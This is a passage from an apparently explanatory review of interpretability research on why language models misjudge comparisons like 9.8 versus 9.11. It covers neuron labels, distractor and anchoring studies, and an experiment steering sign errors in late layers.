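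Using many neurons does not necessarily solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from groups of neurons. The classifiers scored 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels matched the concept and 0.69 with 16 random neurons from one layer, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives.

The labels for Llama are better. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested Transluce's labels on 2,560 neurons, 80 from each layer. For each label, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. For 89.8% of the labels, average activation was higher on the sentences that should activate the neuron. This was the best result of any method they tried on this model, but the test is lenient because any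 difference in the right direction counts as a success.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested whether labels describe what a neuron does to the model's output. They increased one neuron's activation while the model continued openings such as "I think", and did the same with two other neurons. A second language model then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the first neuron's label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the best methods reached only 45% to 50% for neurons and features in MLP layers. Labels based on the text that activates a neuron, including Transluce's, generally did worse than labels based on the neuron's effects. The researchers acknowledge that the test is noisy, so a low score does not prove that a particular label is wrong.

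A component's effect can be quite different from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business but makes the model more likely to write about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another that makes a model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple theme.

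A neuron could therefore respond to Bible verses and affect the 9.11 question without representing anything biblical at that moment. For example, a reference to several verses, such as Luke 9:8–11, gives the lower number first, so a hypothetical neuron that raises the logits of higher numbers after the dash would help the model predict such text. The excerpts that activate it most would be biblical and its label would be accurate, but its function would be to favor higher numbers. Switching off such neurons would produce the same accuracy gain.

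### Arithmetic inside citations and tables

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a clear case of a component whose function is not apparent from the excerpts that activate it most. The component is a feature that helps the model add 36 and 59. It is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

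The same feature is also active in astronomical tables, lists of costs and academic citations. The model is doing addition in the citations too. In one, it has to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the last digit they expected. Someone who saw only the citations might label the feature "journal references" and wrongly consider it irrelevant to arithmetic.

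In an astronomical table, the model had to predict when an observation would end. The observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. The feature was active there for the same reason.

Neurons labeled "Bible verses" could similarly be part of a general system for ordering numbered items, such as verses, dates, software versions and whole numbers. The model would then be misapplying a legitimate number comparison, as the digit explanation holds, even though switching off the "Bible" neurons reduces the error. The analogy is limited because Lindsey and colleagues studied addition in a different model and used features instead of neurons.

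Their experiment also traced how the addition feature affected the answer, which Transluce's did not do for the Bible-verse neurons. Suppressing the addition feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted year, because most of the feature's influence passed through other features that represent the sum. To establish the association explanation, researchers would need to trace a similar path from the Bible-verse neurons to a representation of verse order and then to the answer.

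### A narrower test with features for Bible references

SAE features for Bible references already exist for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and might allow such a test. Neuronpedia lists one from layer 11 that responds to chapter-and-verse markers such as "1:16" and "v.", according to one automatic label, while another label is just "religious texts". A second feature in that layer is labeled both "Bible-style verse references" and "lists and sequences". These labels leave open whether it responds to Bible verses in particular or to sequences in general, which is close to the question at issue.

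According to Neuronpedia, the second feature is active on 0.17% of tokens, about five times as often as the first. That seems high for Bible references alone, so the broader label may be more accurate.

In an SAE, each feature adds its activation, f, times a fixed direction, d, to the residual stream. A researcher can remove one feature by subtracting this product:

x_new = x − f × d

This changes much less than switching off 500 neurons. A researcher would first check whether either feature is active on 9.8 and 9.11, since both features seem to respond to colons and the question has decimal points. If they are active, the researcher could remove each one separately. An improvement from removing only the narrower feature would support the association with Bible verses as the cause of the error, while an improvement from removing only the broader one would suggest that the cause is a general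 ordering of numbered items.

These labels also need checking. On Neuronpedia, another feature in the same layer has the label "the" from one method and a label about Christian doctrine from the other. The tokens that the two Bible-reference features most directly promote are mostly names and code fragments, not verse numbers, so any effect on the comparison would probably have to pass through later layers.

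### Prompts that name the intended reading

If a model mistakes decimals for something else, telling it what the numerals mean should help. TechNode reported that ChatGPT and Kimi corrected their answers when users specified that they meant numerical value, but such a hint could help for other reasons too.

Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, an article for 16x Eval, tried the opposite and asked which version is bigger, which makes 9.11 the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained that it had compared decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but its explanation also treated the numerals as decimals. All the models tested answered the plain question correctly. Newer models may therefore favor the decimal reading so strongly that the word "version" does not always override it. Or they may have learned the answer to this particular question, which had been famous for a year. Testing less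 familiar pairs would help separate these explanations.

*SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested models on software versions more thoroughly. In June 2026, six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, answered 240 questions about whether a version meets a stated requirement. They scored at or near 100% on basic ranges, so they can order versions when the prompt makes clear that the numerals are versions. Overall accuracy was between 80% and 91%, and most errors involved a few special rules.

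For example, in Cargo, the Rust programming language's package manager, the requirement ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, but the models often accepted version 1.0.5. They answered about 60% of the questions on this rule correctly, while always giving the more common answer would score 56%. GPT-5.1 also failed all 26 questions that required treating a short version number as if it ended in zero, such as reading 2 as 2.0. Seeing that 9.8 equals 9.80 requires a similar step.

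The prompt identified the numerals as version numbers, and these models still made mistakes, so an error does not have to come from misinterpreting what the numerals represent. Adding the relevant rule to the prompt corrected most of the errors. Chen and Liu think the models had usually learned the rules but failed to apply them, though they acknowledge that the added rule may instead have supplied missing knowledge. The same uncertainty applies to the hint about numerical value.

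Labeling whole numbers as integers has a limited effect on how models treat them. In the similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected, numerical distance explained about 61% of the variation when the prompt didn't specify a type, 65% when it marked the numbers as integers, and 41% when it marked them as text. By default, then, the models treat numbers much more like integers than like text.

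No published experiment appears to present the same pairs of numbers to Llama as decimals, software versions and Bible verses. Such an experiment would be especially useful with the Bible-verse neurons switched off. If those neurons represent the order of verses, the model should get worse at identifying whether verse 9:8 or 9:11 comes later. If it also gets worse at ordering software versions, the neurons probably have a more general function.

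### Is the plain question ambiguous?

Liang argues that the question "which is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11" has no single right answer without context. On this view, a model that answers 9.11 has made a reasonable guess about what the user meant. Liang also gives Dewey Decimal numbers as an example, but libraries sort those as decimals, with 595.11 before 595.9.

The argument is somewhat plausible, since the question doesn't mention numbers or units. But people usually call a version newer and a verse later, while "bigger" suggests a quantity. The models' written answers also give little sign that they treated 9.9 and 9.11 as versions or verses. In Opper's poll, Llama 3.1 8B generated the statement "in numerical terms, 9.11 is larger than 9.9." A model's explanation may not match its computation, but this statement is wrong whatever the user meant, because it explicitly compares numerical values.

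Recent models treat the plain question as one about decimals. In another poll, Opper asked models whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Fable 5 all compared the numbers as decimals and answered no. Claude Fable 5 also called confusion with version numbers a common mistake.

Adding units would remove the ambiguity, since nobody would read "9.8 kg or 9.11 kg" as two verses or two versions. If a model still said 9.11 kg was heavier, ambiguity would not explain the error, but the associations still might, because neurons can respond to the numerals even when the sentence rules out a biblical reading.

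### Pairs that separate the explanations

The next table shows the answer each way of choosing would produce. A dash means that at least one of the numerals cannot be a verse or a date, so reading them that way gives no reason to expect an error.

| Pair | Larger number | Later verse | Later date | Endings as whole numbers | Shorter number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.8 |
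| 9.1 and 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.11 | 9.1 |
| 9.8 and 9.47 | 9.8 | 9.47 | – | 9.47 | 9.8 |
| 9.8 and 9.311 | 9.8 | – | – | 9.311 | 9.8 |
| 9.3 and 9.311 | 9.311 | – | – | 9.311 | 9.3 |

The column for endings as whole numbers represents the digit explanation. The format explanation has no column because it is about how the answer changes with the prompt's layout. To test it, researchers would have to try each pair in several layouts.

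Comparing 9.8 with 9.47 would test the verse explanation separately from the date explanation, because 9.47 could be a verse but not a date. 9.311 could be neither, so frequent errors in comparing it with 9.8 would favor the digit explanation. Correct answers could mean either that the model compares values or that it picks the shorter number. Comparing 9.3 with 9.311 would distinguish these two possibilities, because here the longer number is larger.

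*AI Got It Wrong* (2025), a blog post, describes an informal test based on a similar idea. Several AI systems had to pick the largest of three numbers with the same whole part and the endings .11, .9 and .099999. Some wrongly chose .11. Strictly comparing the endings as whole numbers would have favored .099999, since 99,999 is more than 11. Reading the numbers as verses or dates fits the error better, but so does a simpler explanation, that the models correctly treated .099999 as small because of the zero after the point and then compared 11 with 9.

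Researchers should also measure the activity of the Bible-verse neurons on each pair. If the neurons are active on 9.311, and switching them off prevents errors there too, "Bible verses" is too narrow a description of what they do. If they are active on 9.11 but not on 9.311, and the errors follow the same pattern, the case for Transluce's explanation becomes much stronger.

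## Do irrelevant words and numbers in the prompt disturb arithmetic in the same way?

The association explanation is hard to test because the suspected cause is part of the question. If the numeral 9.11 activates neurons for dates or Bible verses because of links the model learned in training, a researcher cannot remove that trigger without removing the number. Irrelevant words and numbers elsewhere in a prompt are easier to study, because a researcher can compare the model's answers to a problem with and without an added sentence and attribute any drop in accuracy to that sentence.

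Extra text also changes a prompt's length and layout, and Sandoval found that layout alone can change an answer. The better studies therefore also test prompts with neutral text added, for comparison.

### Word problems with an irrelevant clause

In the best-known test of this kind, Apple's *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems, and added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They called the result NoOp, a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In an example given in The Standard's *Simple maths that stump AI*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The right answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185.

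Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and the models struggled even when the prompt included several solved versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching problems to patterns in their training data instead of reasoning. They suggested that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them. If so, the models may have learned to use every number in a problem. That would also be a learned association, but a much more general one than a link between 9.11 and a date.

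Later evidence suggests many such clauses are not clearly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released its NoOp problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems, and GPT-5.5 labeled each clause as irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Across all the clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o's accuracy had dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. On the 117 problems whose clauses GPT-5.5 considered truly irrelevant, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

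In one of the rejected clauses, officials later reviewed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets and counted them as two-pointers. A model that lowers the player's score after reading this has arguably understood the problem. The drop in accuracy disappeared even for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so progress in AI cannot explain why it disappeared.

The filtered test has weaknesses too. Its 117 problems are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The filter may also have removed the most distracting clauses, because clauses that seem relevant are more ambiguous and models are more likely to use them.

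Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, separated the effect of a clause's numbers from the effect of its meaning. They added three kinds of clause to the same problems and let the models reason in writing. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

| Added clause | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
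|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description without numbers | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral description with numbers | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Seemingly relevant statement with the same numbers | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra text alone made almost no difference. Adding numbers to it lowered accuracy somewhat, even though the text gave no reason to use them, so irrelevant numbers can disturb arithmetic. However, most of the loss came from the clause's meaning, and some of that may reflect ambiguity. Qu and Gomes checked a sample of the clauses by hand to make sure they did not change the right answer, but they had also selected clauses plausible enough to distract.

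### Where the wrong plan forms

In the same study, Qu and Gomes looked for the source of the error inside Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They divide the solution of a word problem into four stages. In one of their examples, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. According to their analysis, the model has dropped the details of the story by layer 22 and chosen the operations by layer 36. At layer 40 it puts the numbers into this plan, giving (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and the remaining layers compute the answer, 18.

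To find which stage fails, they used patching on 346 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model solved a problem correctly with a neutral clause and incorrectly with a misleading one. They copied the activity on the question's tokens from the correct run into the incorrect run. Up to layer 22, this fully restored the model's support for the right answer. By layer 36 it restored only about 10%, presumably because the faulty plan had already passed from the question to later tokens. The misleading clause therefore seems to affect which operations the model chooses, before it does any arithmetic.

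They then looked for the attention heads involved, using 720 wrong answers from 37 problem templates. In each of these answers, the model's written reasoning used a number that appeared only in the irrelevant clause. For every head in layers 23 to 36, the researchers estimated how its attention to the clause affected the first token of the sentence that used this number:

contribution = α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + α₃c₃ + …

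Here α₁ is the head's attention to the first token of the clause, and c₁ is how much each unit of that attention directly raises the target token's logit. The total was clearly positive for 163 heads, which pushed the model toward the distractor, and clearly negative for 134, which pushed it away.

The researchers tested these heads by doubling their output on problems the model had answered wrongly. They also switched the heads off on 4,752 distractor-free problems that the model had answered correctly.

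| Heads | Wrong answers corrected by doubling | Right answers that survived switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that opposed the distractor | 51% | 47% |
| 163 that favored the distractor | 33% | 6% |
| All 297 | 45% | 2% |
| Random heads from other layers | 19% | 98% |

Doubling the 134 opposing heads corrected half of the errors. Doubling random heads corrected about a fifth, so some of the errors disappear under almost any disturbance of this size. The difference of 32 percentage points is a fairer measure of what the opposing heads contribute.

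With all 297 heads switched off, the model failed on nearly every problem it had previously solved, even though these problems contained nothing irrelevant. Evidently, the model also needs the heads that process the distractor to solve ordinary word problems. Sandoval suspected, on much weaker evidence, that a similar overlap was behind the 9.11 error. Transluce, by contrast, improved the model's answers by switching off the Bible-verse neurons.

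The labels "favored" and "opposed" may not describe what the heads mainly do. Doubling the heads that favored the distractor also corrected more errors than doubling random heads, which would be odd if they mainly spread the distraction. Qu and Gomes note that doubling changes everything a head does, including work unrelated to the clause. In Gemma-2-9B, doubling the heads that favored the distractor gave a larger improvement over random heads (15 percentage points) than doubling those that opposed it. The improvements in Qwen2.5-14B were smaller. Switching the heads off was destructive in both models.

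The random heads also came from outside layers 23 to 36, so the comparison shows that something in these layers matters. Other heads in the same layers might have had similar effects.

A further check also suggests that these heads help choose the operations. Two annotators read samples of the failures without knowing which heads were off. They attributed 91% of the failures to wrong or missing operations when the 297 heads were off, compared with 10% when random heads were off. In one problem, a fog bank covers 3 miles of a 42-mile city every 398 minutes, so it needs 5,572 minutes to cover the whole city. With random heads off, the model answered 5,570, a small arithmetic error. With the 297 heads off, it answered 398, which is the time needed to cover only 3 miles.

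### Attention to distractors in wrong answers

Ambiguity is less likely to explain errors when the added text has nothing to do with the problem. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put unrelated documents and chat histories in front of questions from several tests, including AIME25, a set of difficult competition math problems. The score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, fell from 82.7% to 60.0% with either kind of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell less, from 87.7% to 81.3% with a random document and to 83.3% with a random chat. AIME25 has just 30 problems, so Gemini's drops amount to one or two problems each, but the small model's drop is too large to dismiss.

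Lee and colleagues also examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention on simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added. In one prompt, you have a cat and a dog, and the added text gives a 46% probability that the cat weighs 325 grams and the dog 148 grams. The added text received far more strong attention when the model's answer was wrong than when it was right.

This is a correlation, because the researchers compared existing answers without changing the attention. At least two other explanations are possible. Some distractors may resemble the question so closely that they both attract attention and make the problem harder, for example by making it ambiguous. The error may also come first. Once the model has used the cat's weight in a step, it will naturally attend to that weight again as it continues. Attention to a distractor can even be useful, since a model may have to read a sentence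 to recognize that it is irrelevant.

To show that the attention causes the errors, researchers would have to reduce it during a run that ends in a wrong answer and see whether the answer becomes correct. They would also have to reduce attention to other text by the same amount, as a control.

### Unrelated numbers and estimates

An unrelated number can also shift an estimate, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people who had first seen the number 10 and 45% for those who had first seen 65.

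Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put similar questions to six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. Replacing 10 with 65 in the prompt raised the estimates by a median of about 7 percentage points. This does not show that models are less susceptible than people, because the human figure comes from people's stated answers to one question, while the models' figure comes from the probabilities of all the percentages from 0 to 100 across five questions. The prompts also asked whether the true percentage was larger or smaller than the 10 or 65, which gives a model some reason to consider that number.

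In part of *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) removed that reason by putting a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Each model answered 40 questions 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. They counted a question as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the answers changed by more than 20% on average.

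By this standard, the irrelevant number affected 29.0% of the questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 12.8% for GPT-4o, and 5.0% (only two questions) for the large reasoning model Qwen3-235B. These percentages include changes in either direction, so they don't measure how often the estimate moved towards the irrelevant number.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) also measured the direction. They gave four models 100 estimation questions, each with nine possible answers, after a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on a low or high number. In the control prompts, they replaced that number with a string of X's of the same token length.

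On average, answers from both versions of Llama and both versions of Qwen moved towards the irrelevant number. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shift was about 6% of the range of possible answers for low numbers and 2% for high ones. On a question whose answers ranged from 15 to 49 days, that would be about two days for the low number and less than one day for the high one. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shifts would be about five and seven days. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers to only 58% of the questions shifted in the expected direction for both numbers.

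### What the anchoring studies found inside the models

The 2025 studies reveal little about the mechanism. Valencia-Clavijo measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to the probabilities of the answers, but did not examine the model's internal activity. This measure did not always match the model's behavior. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher number often raised the estimate while its measured contribution fell.

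Huang and colleagues patched activity inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions where anchoring had occurred. Activity on the tokens related to the irrelevant number affected the output only before the middle layers. They concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect, but ten questions in one model are weak evidence for a general claim.

Owusu and colleagues studied the connections between components, such as the path from one attention head to another. For each question they calculated

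m = logit(correct answer) − logit(answer matching the irrelevant number)

and ranked the connections by their estimated influence on the change in m between the control prompt and the prompt with the number. They then tested the ranking. They ran the control prompt, kept the activity along the top-ranked connections, and replaced the rest with activity from the other prompt. If the connections they kept carry the effect, m should stay near its control value.

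In Llama, the most influential connections start mainly in the earlier layers, which agrees with the patching result. In Qwen, they start in the middle and later layers, so anchoring does not always depend mainly on early layers. Within each model, an irrelevant number seems to affect the answer through mostly the same connections whether it is low or high. Low and high numbers shared about two thirds of the top 5% of connections, and connections chosen with low numbers reproduced the effect of high numbers almost as well as those chosen with high numbers, and vice versa.

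The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used in most studies of the 9.11 error. For high numbers, changes in m correlated only weakly (0.18) with the shift in the estimate. For low numbers, the top 5% of connections recovered 41% of the change in m, so much of the effect in this model must pass through weaker connections.

### Losing support for the right answer without copying the wrong one

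Models may make anchoring and NoOp errors simply because they copy irrelevant material from the prompt into their answers. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models become more likely to output almost any token that appears in the prompt, even a randomly chosen word. They traced the effect to between 3% and 10% of the attention heads and greatly reduced it by switching those heads off.

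Copying alone cannot explain the 9.11 error. The question contains both "8" and "11", so a general tendency to repeat tokens from the prompt would raise both logits and would not by itself make the logit for "11" higher.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a different effect. Putting "Computers are useful" before the prompt "The capital of Germany is" lowers a model's logit for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence names no other city. A higher logit for "computers" would make "Berlin" less probable, but it would not lower the logit for "Berlin".

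The researchers looked for attention heads that attend to the irrelevant text and also contribute less to the right answer when that text is present, which they called intrusion heads. They then split each head's output into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else. The first part promoted words related to the irrelevant text but had almost no direct effect on the right answer. Most of the drop in support for the right answer came from the second part, because the question itself was contributing less.

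One likely reason is that an attention head's weights always add up to 100%. If a head that attended only to the question now gives 30% of its attention to the added sentence, the question contributes 30% less through that head, as long as nothing else changes. The head then supports the right answer less, even if it copies nothing harmful from the added sentence.

Kukreja and colleagues found these heads on two non-numerical tasks, recalling facts and working out which person a sentence refers to. They then tested about ten of the heads in each of four models on other tasks, including two sets of grade-school word problems with irrelevant information. Blocking the heads from reading the context that contained this information restored 57.3% of the lost accuracy on one set and 58.5% on the other. The mechanism therefore seems to extend to arithmetic, although none of the tasks compares decimals.

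In Transluce's experiment, the Bible-verse neurons could cause the error by raising the logit of "11", the later verse, or by lowering the logit of "8", the right answer. Measuring both logits before and after switching off the neurons could distinguish these possibilities, which accuracy alone cannot do.

### How far this supports the association explanation

The association explanation requires that activity irrelevant to a calculation can change its result. Experiments with added text, some of them well controlled, show that this happens in several families of models. They make the explanation more plausible in general, but they do not show that neurons for Bible verses or dates cause the 9.11 error.

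A distracting sentence is separate from the problem, so a model could in principle ignore it. But in the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the tokens that might activate neurons for verses or dates are the same ones that the model must compare. The findings about model internals are also hard to apply to this question, since they mostly concern attention heads that move information from one part of a prompt to another, while Transluce's explanation concerns neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Models also make arithmetic mistakes, such as getting the sign of a result wrong, when the prompt contains nothing irrelevant, so an error is not in itself a sign of interference.

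A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence by adding the suspected association to the prompt. One prompt would begin with a few numbered Bible verses, another with a list of house numbers containing the same numerals, and both would end with the question about 9.8 and 9.11. If the verses caused more errors than the house numbers, and switching off the Bible-verse neurons removed the difference, that would show that the association with the Bible affects this comparison. If both passages caused equally many errors, a general tendency to order numerals as whole numbers would be the better explanation.

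## Does suppressing the unwanted signal repair the errors reliably?

Switching off the Bible-verse neurons removed nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors in Transluce's test. But every question in that test had the same form, and the right answer was always the number with the shorter ending. A repair that people could rely on would have to pass at least five tests:

- New examples: it corrects errors on questions that the researchers did not use to design it.
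- Opposite answers: it does no harm where the suppressed answer is right, as in a comparison of 9.1 with 9.11.
- Other abilities: the model can still do what it could do before, including answering questions about the Bible.
- Rewording: it works when the same question has a different wording or layout.
- Other models: the same method works elsewhere, even if the neurons or layers differ.

The most thorough test of suppression in arithmetic concerns a different error, a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a long calculation. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studies this error in five open models with 14 billion to 72 billion parameters.

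### One wrong sign in a long calculation

The models had two tasks. In one, they had to find the determinant of a four-by-four grid of whole numbers, which is a single number calculated from the grid. The usual method splits the problem into four smaller determinants and combines them with signs that alternate between plus and minus. The other task was integration by parts, a rule in calculus that adds a new minus sign to the solution each time one applies it:

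∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

On one determinant problem, Qwen2.5-72B answered 323 when the right answer was 83. It had calculated all four smaller determinants correctly, and its last line should have been

345 − 160 − 120 + 18 = 83

The model wrote a minus sign before the third term where the method requires a plus. The term was already negative, so the extra minus turned −120 into +120 and raised the total by 240. The rest of the arithmetic was correct.

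As with 9.8 and 9.11, the result depends on a choice between two tokens, so researchers can follow the difference between two logits:

lead = logit(sign the model wrote) − logit(other sign)

Agarwal and colleagues gave the models 18,145 problems and collected the solutions that first went wrong at a sign. They used 1,000 right and wrong solutions to find the layers that determine the sign and kept another 2,253 for testing. Before testing each model, they recorded their predictions and what would count as success, and 23 of the 29 predictions they scored came true. For every measurement, they gave the model its own written solution up to the token before the sign, so the earlier steps were always the same.

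### Late layers that push towards minus

The lead of the written sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of wrong solutions, depending on the model and task. It usually peaked just as late in correct solutions, so a late peak does not by itself indicate an error.

Some late layers push towards a minus sign even when the correct sign is plus. The clearest examples are layers 75 and 78 of Qwen2.5-72B. In determinants where this model correctly wrote a plus, layer 75 still shifted the logit difference by about one in favor of minus. The model got these signs right because layer 77 pushed strongly the other way.

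The push in layer 78 was present before the model's chat training. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that it comes from written mathematics, where people write −67 with a sign but 67 without one, though they did not count signs in any training data. If they are right, its origin is similar to the one Transluce proposed for the 9.11 error, since in both cases a common pattern in text affects a calculation in which it is irrelevant.

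A fixed push towards minus cannot explain all the errors, because the sign in question was a plus in about a third of the wrong solutions. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 strengthens whichever sign the model is about to write.

### Subtracting the sign direction

To weaken the push towards minus, Agarwal and colleagues first calculated a direction that separates the two signs:

d = w("−") − w("+")

Here w is the list of weights that the model uses to calculate a token's logit from the final residual stream. Moving the stream along d raises the logit for minus relative to the logit for plus. After a small adjustment, they scaled d to length 1 and used it to change the output m of two late MLP layers:

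m_new = m − α(m · d)d

The product m · d measures how strongly the layer pushes towards minus. Setting α = 1 removes this push, while setting α = 3 turns a push of 2 towards minus into a push of 4 towards plus. The main results use α = 3, so they come from reversing the signal, a much stronger intervention than suppressing it.

The suppression strength, α, makes a large difference. In a test on 163 of Llama's determinant errors, α = 1 flipped 14 signs and α = 3 flipped 71. When the researchers removed the push from five late layers at once while Llama did integration by parts, the average lead fell from 14.61 to 7.52, but only one of 21 signs flipped. Transluce set neurons' activations to zero, which is closer to α = 1.

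The table shows what α = 3 did to solutions that the researchers had kept for testing.

| Model and task | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions | Right minus signs broken | Right plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, integration | 13 of 14 (93%) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | 42 of 121 (35%) | 74 of 76 (97%) | 0 of 54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integration | 39 of 56 (70%) | 71 of 91 (78%) | 62 of 65 (95%) |
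| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | 39 of 114 (34%) | 53 of 90 (59%) | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 15 of 28 (54%) | 63 of 150 (42%) | No cases |
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70 of 93 (75%) | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, integration | 10 of 25 (40%) | 0 of 50 | No cases |
| Qwen2.5-72B, determinants | 6 of 25 (24%) | 49 of 123 (40%) | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-4-14B, integration | 3 of 68 (4%) | 0 of 93 | 0 of 53 |
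| Phi-4-14B, determinants | 5 of 122 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |

The best result, 13 of 14 on Llama, comes from a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%, and including the earlier batch lowers the rate to 81% (21 of 26). Still, the effect of the direction is real, since subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped only one sign in 923 cases.

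Flipping a sign does not always correct it. In Llama's determinants, 9 of the 42 flips made a correct sign wrong, in solutions that also had other errors. A corrected sign also does not guarantee a correct final answer. The researchers could not score complete solutions on a large scale because the solutions were about 4,000 characters long and the models often failed to finish with a readable answer after a strong intervention.

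### The cost to right answers

The intervention flipped 35% of the minus signs in Llama's wrong determinants, but it also broke 97% of the minus signs in its correct ones. On integration, Llama produced only one correct minus sign in the test set, and the intervention broke it, as it had all 23 correct ones in the earlier batch.

The intervention also changed correct minus signs, which it would not have done if it had restored the calculation. It reduces the support for minus without using any information about the numbers in the grid, so it cannot distinguish a wrong minus sign from a correct one. For example, if a wrong minus sign leads by 6 logits in one solution and a correct one leads by 6 in another, lowering both leads by 8 flips both signs.

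Another of the study's experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers averaged a late layer's activity over right solutions and copied the average into wrong ones. If a signal for correctness at that layer had differed between right and wrong solutions, this should have corrected many signs. But when both sets of solutions had the same written sign, copying at layer 77 of Llama corrected none of 189 errors, and copying at layer 79 corrected eight.

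The intervention can also add minus signs, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as removing them. The formula multiplies a layer's push by 1 − α, so with α = 3 it also reverses a push towards plus. In Llama, it turned 29 of 68 wrong plus signs in determinants into minus signs. It changed none of Llama's 54 correct plus signs, however, so its effects on the two signs are not symmetrical.

Applying the intervention to every problem would do far more harm than good. Llama solved 2,306 of 2,850 determinants, and the researchers identified 234 sign errors among the rest. In the tests, the intervention broke 74 of 130 right solutions and corrected the sign in 62 of 189 wrong ones. If these rates held for all the problems, it would break about 1,300 right solutions and correct the sign in about 77 wrong ones. Applying it only to wrong signs would avoid this damage, but would require already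 knowing which signs were wrong.

Qwen2.5-72B on integration is an encouraging exception. The intervention flipped 10 of 25 wrong minus signs and none of 50 correct ones. The same intervention generally shifted errors more than correct answers, which may have protected the correct signs here. But this model never wrote a plus sign at these positions, so the result does not show how the intervention would affect one.

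Transluce's control with random neurons can show that an intervention is specific to some signal, but not that the signal is the mistake. In the sign study, random directions also had almost no effect while the chosen direction had a large one, yet intervening on the chosen direction still made some right answers wrong.

### Why Phi-4 resisted

The intervention flipped only 4% of Phi-4's minus signs on determinants and 4% on integrations. The location of the decision alone suggested that Phi-4 would be easy to change, because the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 97% of the wrong determinants and 100% of the wrong integrations.

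One reason is the size of the wrong sign's lead over the correct one. In the batch used to find the layers, Phi-4's median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits, so the wrong sign was about 54 million times as probable as the correct one. In most other groups of errors, the median was between 0.5 and 7.5. With α = 3, the intervention reduced Phi-4's leads to about 58% of their original size. A lead of 17.8 would become 10.3, which would still make the wrong sign about 30,000 times as probable. The only two signs that flipped in this batch started with leads below 4.

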